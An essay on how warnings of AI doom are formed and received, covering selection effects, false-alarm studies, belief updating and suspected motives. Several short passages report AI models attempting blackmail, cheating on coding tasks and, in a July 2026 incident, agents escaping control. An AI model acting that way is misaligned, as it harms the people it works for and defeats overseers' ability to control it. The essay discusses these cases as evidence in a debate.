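Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, posted *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. It traces the problem to the arguments behind the forecasts. Sempere put the chance of AI doom by 2070 at about 10% and was uneasy about people who put it at 80%. He wrote that a small, clever community had spent years finding reasons to expect doom, and that no community had spent as long looking for reasons not to.

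A member of his forecasting group compared this with Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so a newcomer will find an answer to every common objection and may conclude that the believers have won the argument. Someone who hears the case for AI doom and thinks it absurd is similarly unlikely to spend ten years refuting it, so the best version of their objection never gets written.

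Collecting more good arguments for doom can't show how far selection has inflated belief in it. Suppose it takes about 50 hours of searching to find one persuasive argument on either side, whoever is right. People who expect doom search for 1,000 hours and find 20, while sceptics search for 50 hours and find one. If the believers search for another 1,000 hours, they'll have 40. Each new argument may be clever and hard to answer, and a reader who adds them up will grow more confident, but the total mostly reflects how long each side searched. To learn more, the reader would have to compare how quickly each side finds good arguments when both search equally hard, or see which arguments hold up when someone with a motive to refute them tries to.

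The case for doom is a chain of plausible steps, and at each step a reader has to judge whether anyone has looked properly for the flaw. A mathematical proof would not require this judgment, because it is just as valid if only one side looked for it.

Sempere also thought social pressure played a part. He found it suspicious that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often came to think AI more dangerous, and said that taking people away from their normal lives makes them easier to persuade of anything, true or false. He had taken part in a rationality camp for young people that did this to a degree he found alarming. He also quoted a former member of the Center for Applied Rationality, one of its co-founders, who said its workshops had a purpose, usually hidden, of "luring people into being scared about AI risk". A commenter who had attended two of the workshops thought neither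 had been dishonest, and had heard conflicting accounts from former staff.

Another commenter found experts with high estimates of the risk fairly persuasive, but marked their numbers down to about 5% to allow for the sort of bias Sempere described. They realised that this could encourage experts to exaggerate. If everyone halves what they hear, an expert who believes 20% has to say 40% for listeners to arrive at 20%. Someone else doubted that experts did this, but was suspicious of the 5%. They argued that estimates of something so uncertain ought to range over several orders of magnitude, yet hardly anyone said 0.1%, so perhaps people who said 5% just meant that they couldn't rule it out.

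### Calm claims spread too

In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a commenter who thought Valentine's trauma theory unlikely offered what they considered a better version of his argument, which was that predictions of doom or salvation spread because the stakes are enormous and people can't feel the difference between a one-in-a-million chance and no chance. This explanation combines probability neglect in individuals with the selection of ideas in groups. Valentine liked this version, and said that nobody could know how much their estimate of the danger was inflated until they had seriously checked for influences like these.

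True warnings also spread quickly. If a bridge has collapsed, drivers will, with good reason, pass on that news much more often than the news that another bridge is fine. The fact that people like to repeat a claim is therefore no evidence that it's false, but it does mean that hearing the claim for the hundredth time should add very little to one's confidence.

Accomplished researchers outside the community have also come to fear AI doom. One commenter on Valentine's post found it implausible that so many of them would reason well about everything else and go wrong only on this. Hinton is a good example, since he had a reputation to lose and didn't need LessWrong's approval. But Sempere pointed out that people in the industry may already have absorbed the safety community's ideas, which makes it hard to find a fully independent expert opinion.

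Reassuring claims have advantages too, because an AI company's investors would rather hear that its product is safe, and most people would rather not hear that they may soon die. If investors pass on calm forecasts five times as often as alarming ones, the 20 alarming forecasts in the example fall to about 5% of what they see. An investor and a LessWrong reader could then get opposite impressions from the same 100 forecasters. A commenter on Sempere's post thought social pressure distorted views less inside the AI safety community than outside it, where people dismiss the idea of AI overthrowing humanity as science fiction before considering it.

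Some pressures encourage a mix of alarm and calm. A commenter on Taylor's essay observed that universities and think tanks do best by saying that a new technology has great promise and great risks, because then everybody needs their advice. There is no reason to expect all these biases to cancel out, and the balance probably differs for each audience.

### Testing for distortion

In Valentine's thread, somebody suggested checking whether people in AI safety choose topics for their emotional pull or for their usefulness. Valentine's memories provide some evidence. He wrote that conversations at rationalist parties in the 2010s often drifted to horrors such as infinite torture, or to the possibility that one is a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed by chance from random particles. He thought most of these topics were at best irrelevant. But people talk about many useless things at parties, so what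 they choose to work on would be a better measure.

A fair test would need one group to rate how useful each topic is, and another to rate how gripping it is, before anyone counts how much time the community spends on it. Timelines would be a difficult case, because even a community that cared only about usefulness would discuss them a good deal. Anyone deciding whether to raise the alarm needs to know how near the danger is.

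Researchers could also measure the preference for alarming claims directly, using LessWrong's record of how readers vote on each post. They could remove the conclusions from posts that argue for earlier or later dates, ask outsiders to grade the reasoning, and check whether alarming posts get more votes than calm ones with the same grade. That would replace the invented factor of five with a measured one, at least for LessWrong.

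The effect of moving to the Bay Area is harder to isolate, because people who move there hear new arguments as well as make new friends. Researchers could give the same arguments to people who don't move and compare how much more worried each group becomes. If only those who moved became more worried, that would suggest social pressure.

Individual forecasters can also check whether they have allowed for the chance that an argument is badflawed. Sempere distinguishes the probability an argument implies from the probability someone should hold after making that allowance. For instance, if someone finds an argument that implies an 80% chance of doom, thinks it has an even chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 5% if it isn't, their estimate should be about 43%. Sempere suspected that some of the most worried people skipped this step. He had met someone who gave a 96% chance of doom by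 2070 and had also done badly on a tool that checks whether people's stated confidence matches how often they are right.

Katja Grace also suggests, though she calls it a weak guess and possibly unfair, that people who worry about AI tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited. For example, they assume that a feedback loop will be overwhelming, or that a regulation is worthless if it wouldn't stop every dangerous project. A reader can check for this by asking how strong each force in an argument would have to be for the conclusion to follow, and whether anyone has measured its strength.

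Valentine wanted a test for *AI 2027* because, if its predictions failed, people could say either that fear had distorted them or that the warning had worked. The scenario's intermediate steps could provide one. If the warning worked, AI should have become about as capable as forecast, while companies or governments visibly held it back from the most dangerous uses. If fear distorted the forecast, AI should have fallen well short even though nobody restrained it. The scenario's mixed record so far doesn't look like steady exaggeration, but it only tests beliefs about what AI can do, not about whether such an AI would kill anyone.

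## False alarms, suspected motives and public trust

The earlier comparison of alarm's benefits and harms relied partly on a guess that a false alarm would make a later danger slightly more lethal. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but researchers have studied it for tornadoes, because the US National Weather Service issues many warnings and about three-quarters of them are false alarms.

### Tornadoes and the boy who cried wolf

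In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 did more harm in places with a higher false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. They estimated that a ratio one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between places) was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries, other things being equal.

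As a rough estimate for AI, suppose a later danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and one famous false alarm does as much damage as that difference in the ratio. The false alarm would then raise the danger's chance of killing everyone by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points, instead of the one point assumed earlier. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, raising the alarm would help only if the chance of imminent doom were above about 15–30%, instead of 13%.

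But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, and didn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of each event about what they had done. If a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone there had taken any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet about 65% of the people surveyed thought false alarms were very rare in their area, and their impressions didn't reliably track the real ratio. It is hard to see how false alarms that people hadn't noticed could have put them off, so perhaps the counties with higher ratios differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

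Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States. Neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken action. In two of the surveys, people estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms, but the real figure for their counties was nearly 90%. After a false alarm they mostly felt relieved and grateful, and they were no angrier than before. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, and 38% more likely to second-guess it. These are people's own reports, though, and those who say they will listen may not do so.

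People's opinion of the forecaster seems to matter more than how many mistakes it makes. In Ripberger, Silva and colleagues' *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), people who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Lim and colleagues similarly found that people who considered the alerts accurate were more likely to report acting on them.

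A single false alarm may do little harm to public trust. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and sent alerts to more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards. Most were still willing to follow the alerts, although they were less forgiving of a false earthquake alert than of a false missile alert.

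Repeated false alarms can be worse. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes the town of Carnation, where the alarm for a nearby dam has gone off falsely several times. Each time, the mayor drives to the evacuation site and nobody joins him. One resident said another alarm would probably still give her a rush of panic, but she would wait to find out whether it was real. Campaigners who lose the public's trust in this way may still frighten people without getting them to act.

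People can become less responsive to accurate warnings too. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* reports that civilians reacted less to air-raid alerts as the war went on, and that the accuracy of the alerts didn't explain the decline. It estimates that people's responses prevented 35–45% of civilian casualties, and that a sustained response could have prevented a further 8–15% of casualties in the later periods. Targeted government messages made people more responsive again.

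Tornado warnings have several advantages over warnings about AI. Everyone knows that tornadoes are real, about one warning in four comes true, and taking shelter usually takes only a few minutes. Nobody can build a record of correct warnings about human extinction, and halting AI in response to one would be very expensive.

### What a quiet year should do to belief

How much trust a warner should lose after a false alarm depends on what the listener thought of the warner before it. Suppose a warner raises the alarm and nothing happens, and the listener had thought the warner equally likely to be reliable or to raise the alarm every year. In a year without danger, a reliable warner has a 10% chance of raising the alarm, and the other kind is certain to raise it.

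Among 200 such warners, 100 of each kind, ten of the reliable ones would raise a false alarm in a safe year, as would all 100 who are always alarmed. The chance that a warner who raises a false alarm is reliable is therefore 10 in 110, or about 9%. After a second false alarm it would be about 1%. Even a listener who was at first 90% sure that the warner was reliable should be only 47% sure after one false alarm.

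Now suppose the listener is asking about the danger instead of the person. They think there is a 50% chance that the danger is real and, if it is, a 20% chance that disaster comes by the end of 2028. Of 200 possible worlds, 100 have no danger and so no disaster. The danger is real in the other 100, but 80 of them also reach the end of 2028 without disaster. If 2028 ends without disaster, the chance that the danger is real is therefore 80 in 180, or 44%, and the listener should be slightly less worried than before.

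The calculation changes if the forecast puts more weight on those years:

| Chance of the danger arriving by the end of 2028, if it is real | Belief that it is real after a quiet 2028, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 9% |

The last row matches the answer in the example about the warner because the arithmetic is the same. A quiet year counts heavily against a claim only if the claim implied that a quiet year was unlikely.

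This also helps to explain why the Weather Service can keep most of its audience when three out of four of its tornado warnings are false alarms. That figure is the share of warnings that fail, whereas the 10% in the example is the share of safe periods in which a warner raises the alarm. On most days the Weather Service issues no tornado warning for a given town, so people can see that it isn't always alarmed. People who warn about AI rarely issue anything like an all-clear. Kokotajlo came close in 2025 when he said his timelines had lengthened, but far more people had seen the year in the title of *AI 2027*.

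### The quarrel over 2028

Valentine suspected that the community was always alarmed, so he saw another dire year without doom as strong evidence about the people giving the warnings. If most of his critics' forecasts gave doom only a small chance of arriving before 2028, as the commenter who objected to the date had said, they had little reason to change their minds about the danger when it didn't arrive.

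Valentine replied in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that almost everything he heard was about AGI arriving in the next few years, not in a decade. Another commenter said an outsider would get that impression because longer forecasts had nothing comparable to *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Both had their own websites, and *AI 2027* also had animated graphics and a well-known co-writer.

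That commenter proposed a more limited test. If the world in 2028 looks much as it did in 2025, then whatever process brings such forecasts to people's attention is producing bad predictions, and anyone who became worried because of it should reconsider. This test would be fair to listeners, who can judge only the forecasts that reach them, and to forecasters who had always named later dates. Valentine added that people who had relied on that process to spread their message should reconsider too.

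Others suggested better dates for testing the forecasts themselves. One preferred 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power should slow substantially by about 2030 if AI hasn't transformed the world by then. Another thought there could be signs by 2027 or 2028, such as companies declining to start building five-gigawatt training systems. Valentine objected that these all test when powerful AI will come. He wanted to know what people would observe if emotional distress, rather than the evidence, was producing so much talk of doom. A slowdown in data-centre construction can't show whether distress is the cause.

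Some claims in the thread had no date. One commenter, who evaluates language models professionally, believed that a single insight could close at least half of the remaining distance to AGI, but wouldn't describe it in case that helped somebody build AGI. Another complained that hiding frightening ideas stops anyone from finding the mistakes in them, and said the first commenter should at least name a date by which they would admit being wrong. Valentine wrote that he couldn't tell an honest report of a complicated argument from an idea that was spreading because it was frightening, so he mostly ignored such claims.

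To stay honest, the commenter had written down specific predictions and stored them somewhere safe. Giving them to someone trustworthy, with a date for opening them, could help other people too. Readers would eventually learn whether the commenter had been right, and nobody would have to publish a dangerous idea in the meantime.

One participant expected the test to settle nothing. They predicted that in 2028 Valentine would conclude that rationalists never change their minds about doom, and most rationalists would conclude that they had been right to ignore him because they had never expected AGI by then. The forecasts of November 2026 make this a little less likely. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. If none does, that would count against them far more than it would have against most forecasters in 2025. But a missed forecast would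 be evidence about what AI can do, and only indirectly about doom.

### Hearing "10% by 2027"

A commenter suggested that people might publicise a scenario like *AI 2027* because they put the chance of transformative AI by 2027 at 10%, about a hundred times most people's estimate. Valentine expected most people to hear 10% as either "no" or "yes". By 2028, Valentine thought, they would either have forgotten *AI 2027* or be citing its failure as a reason to dismiss other warnings, including ones their authors considered more likely.

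Experiments on weather forecasts are more encouraging. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Making false alarms slightly rarer did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

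In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (2022), Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues gave 489 students seven forecasts for each of 40 imaginary storms. Some students saw the usual tornado "watches" and "warnings", others saw colour codes, and others saw percentages. Those who saw percentages understood the forecasts best, made the best decisions and trusted the forecasts most. Colour codes led students to overestimate the chance of a tornado and to confuse its likelihood with its severity.

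Giving the public a percentage is useful only if people also know what they would lose by acting and by not acting. At the start of each storm, students lost 303 points if they took shelter and 1,500 if a tornado caught them. Anyone who had to decide at once should have sheltered only if the chance of a tornado was above about 20%, so a 10% forecast was a reason not to shelter. A 10% chance of extinction, however, would be a reason to do a great deal to prevent it.

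The students also had 40 storms to learn what the percentages meant, but nobody can learn what "a 10% chance of doom" means by seeing one in ten such warnings come true. The students who were given percentages saw one in every forecast, whereas a headline writer can leave the number out.

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcanoes, says that people stop complying with alerts fastest when they take them as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It recommends describing an alert as a raised level of risk, as fire-danger ratings do. An AI research group could likewise publish its estimate of the risk every month. If the estimate sometimes fell, listeners would have evidence that the group wasn't always alarmed.

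What warners do after a warning also matters. In June 2026, Wellington, New Zealand, ordered people near the coast to evacuate before a storm swell. One buoy recorded a wave of about ten metres, but the damage on shore was limited, and critics asked whether officials had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, write that false alarms generally don't stop people from responding well, provided they understand the basis for the warning. They want officials to publish a review after each emergency, explaining what happened and why they acted. Lifland and Kokotajlo did something similar when they graded their own AI scenario.

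A review can help only if people are willing to believe it. Eaves and colleagues mention a mayor who refused to declare an emergency before a cyclone in April 2026 and suggested that New Zealand was becoming "woke" about such declarations. They think apparent warning fatigue is often distrust of the institutions that issue the warnings, which fewer false alarms wouldn't fix.

### Succeeding too soon

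In 2023, as famous scientists and company heads were signing statements about extinction from AI, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that the campaign might have succeeded too soon. The writer thought the danger was probably more than ten years away, so by 2028 the alarm could look silly, much as many people came to see *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about the exhaustion of the planet's resources. Politicians who had spoken up would then be embarrassed just as the most dangerous period was beginning.

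The writer advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew when the danger would come, and that it could easily take more than a decade. The writer also advised them to ally with the people working on AI's present harms, who would probably look right in five years.

One reader replied that AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf. The writer accepted this as a strong counter-argument. Another reader disagreed and expected people to enjoy AI's benefits, see no catastrophe, and blame the "doomers" for slowing down something wonderful.

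So far the optimistic reader has been closer to the truth. Public concern about AI in Pew's polls was as high in 2026 as in August 2023, and Coxon's warning got more attention than earlier ones. But the pessimistic reader wasn't entirely wrong. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, opens with a rogue AI model and experts calling for a halt, then reveals that he is describing March 2023. That month's letter didn't say that doom would come within three years, and Serazio doesn't claim it did, but many readers will come away thinking they have heard all this before.

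### Doom without a date

Leaving the date out of a warning keeps it from becoming a false alarm, but also from earning trust by coming true on time. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a broader version of this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that, according to critics, their work will destroy the world.

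Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can check it before it is too late. They don't ask for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence already exists. Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour by existing AI models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic rants, as signs that AIs develop alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is rare and distinctly human. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone.

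They have found a weakness. If a model's attempt at blackmail makes the theory more likely, then a model that could have tried blackmail and didn't must make the theory less likely, if only slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably say that friendly talk is weak evidence, but they can't count bad behaviour as evidence and ignore good behaviour.

Their reply about human drives is less convincing. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also cause a disaster, so AIs needn't be alien to be dangerous. Another argued that many of the relevant behaviours won't appear until AI is very capable, and that when researchers produce them in the laboratory, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. On this view, it is a mistake to ask for empirical evidence of a future danger, because a logical argument can be sound without it. An argument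 can be sound without such evidence, but only if each step is right.

The two sides also disagree about how AI will develop, which people can observe. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because a superintelligence that tries to kill everyone will succeed. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI is hard to control but can't take over, much like Microsoft now. During that period, engineers could find and fix problems, as they did between the early GPT models and GPT-5.

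The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 looks like an event from that middle period, since the agents were capable enough to escape but too weak to do lasting damage. Barnett and colleagues could cite it as the warning they had predicted, while Yudkowsky and Soares could cite it as evidence that control is getting worse. The behavior of stronger models will be more informative, because similar incidents should become rarer or milder if engineers can learn from them. One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or what they supposedly imply. Nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct, but people could bet now on whether such incidents become rarer or milder over the next few models, and the winner could collect.

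### Believers after the date passes

The common assumption that believers become more fervent when a prophecy fails comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, who predicted in 1954 that a flood would destroy the world and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. According to the book, when neither came, the group kept its beliefs and started looking for converts.

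Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, reports nearly the opposite. Martin recanted, and the group stopped trying to win converts and broke up. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a forum post that quotes his paper's summary, adds that members had sought converts well before the predicted date. The researchers had also interfered with the group, for instance by faking psychic messages. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

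According to the blog Skeptophilia, Kelly also notes that later researchers who watched other groups through a failed apocalypse generally didn't see what Festinger and his colleagues had described. One example is Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden's 1962 study of a Pentecostal sect. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a news report that says Kelly's work clearly exposes ethical breaches but that some people don't accept his larger conclusion.

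The forum post points out that Yudkowsky relied on the book in his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". He argued that when events contradict a group's beliefs, the doubters leave first, which makes the remaining members more extreme. That could still happen, but one of his main examples now looks unreliable.

If Kelly is right, critics have less reason to assume that people who fear AI doom will become more committed when a predicted year passes. Campaigners may have to worry that their supporters will leave, even if the danger is real but comes later than predicted. Neither outcome is certain, because AI forecasters have evidence that Martin lacked, and they can revise a date without giving up their other beliefs.

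### Whether doom is a sales pitch

Listeners also ask what people who warn of AI doom stand to gain. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, lists several incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. A company that trains large models may want governments to burden its competitors with regulation. Founders can attract investors by implying that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Frightening claims are cheap publicity, and they let a company present its own product as the safe one. Ng has also seen people begin with mild warnings, enjoy the praise and become steadily more alarmist, partly because they felt they had to stay consistent with their earlier claims.

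Ng then says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he would rather argue about whether a policy is good. If incentives were enough to refute an argument, they would refute his too, since he describes himself in his newsletter as strongly in favour of open-source AI, which strict rules might restrict.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". He was reacting to an Anthropic report from June 2026 about AI that improves itself beyond human control. He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing as long as less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they must stop immediately and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people for money.

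This leaves out people who think the danger is real but that one company stopping by itself wouldn't reduce it. Ford is a poor comparison because its customers would be safe from fire if it stopped making the truck, while a superintelligence built by a rival could kill Anthropic's customers along with everyone else. This reasoning is convenient for a company that wants to continue. One test of it is whether the company asks for rules that would bind itself.

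Newport wants the companies to act like ordinary consumer-product makers and say they don't intend to cause existential damage. One of his readers brought up the fossil-fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew their products posed grave risks and hid it. If AI companies do believe they are building something dangerous, they would be hiding it too by following Newport's advice. He says that, as a computer scientist, he can assure people that useful AI products needn't involve any such danger. If he is right, that is a good reason for calm, but we can't tell whether he is right by looking at the companies' motives.

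Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes a more careful version of the charge. He grants that the risks may be real and the fear sincere, but argues that warnings of doom still work as advertising, intentionally or not, because an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle a customer's work emails. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at enormous valuations.

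His own research raises a doubt about this. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If talk of extinction sold products, one would expect to find it in those commercials. Investors may respond differently from customers, but many would worry that a government might restrict or shut down a company that calls its product deadly.

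As with the warner who is always alarmed, a listener should learn nothing from a company's warning of doom if the company would give it whether or not it believed it. A warning is more informative when the speaker gives up something to make it. Coxon, for example, lost his Anthropic shares by resigning. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take such shares away. The sales-pitch theory also does little to explain warnings from academics and campaigners who have no AI to sell.

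The motives of company heads who call for regulation are harder to judge. Amodei asked for a slowdown and for laws that would also bind Anthropic, as Newport's argument would lead one to hope. But the company in front has the least to lose if everybody slows down, and Ng would point out that large companies can afford to comply with rules that might ruin small ones. A proposal is more convincing if it would hurt the proposer most, for example a limit that applies only to the most powerful models.

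Giving up money shows that people believe what they say, but they can still be wrong, as Dorothy Martin's presumably sincere followers were. Likewise, a suspected motive is a reason to rely less on a speaker's word, but not to ignore evidence that others can check.

Pollsters seem to have asked very little about whether the public believes the people who warn of AI doom. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 82% of American voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. Voters could say this because they think executives exaggerate the danger to sell shares or because they think executives are recklessly building something deadly, so the answer doesn't show whether they believe the executives' warnings. People with either view might want the government to have an independent inspector check.
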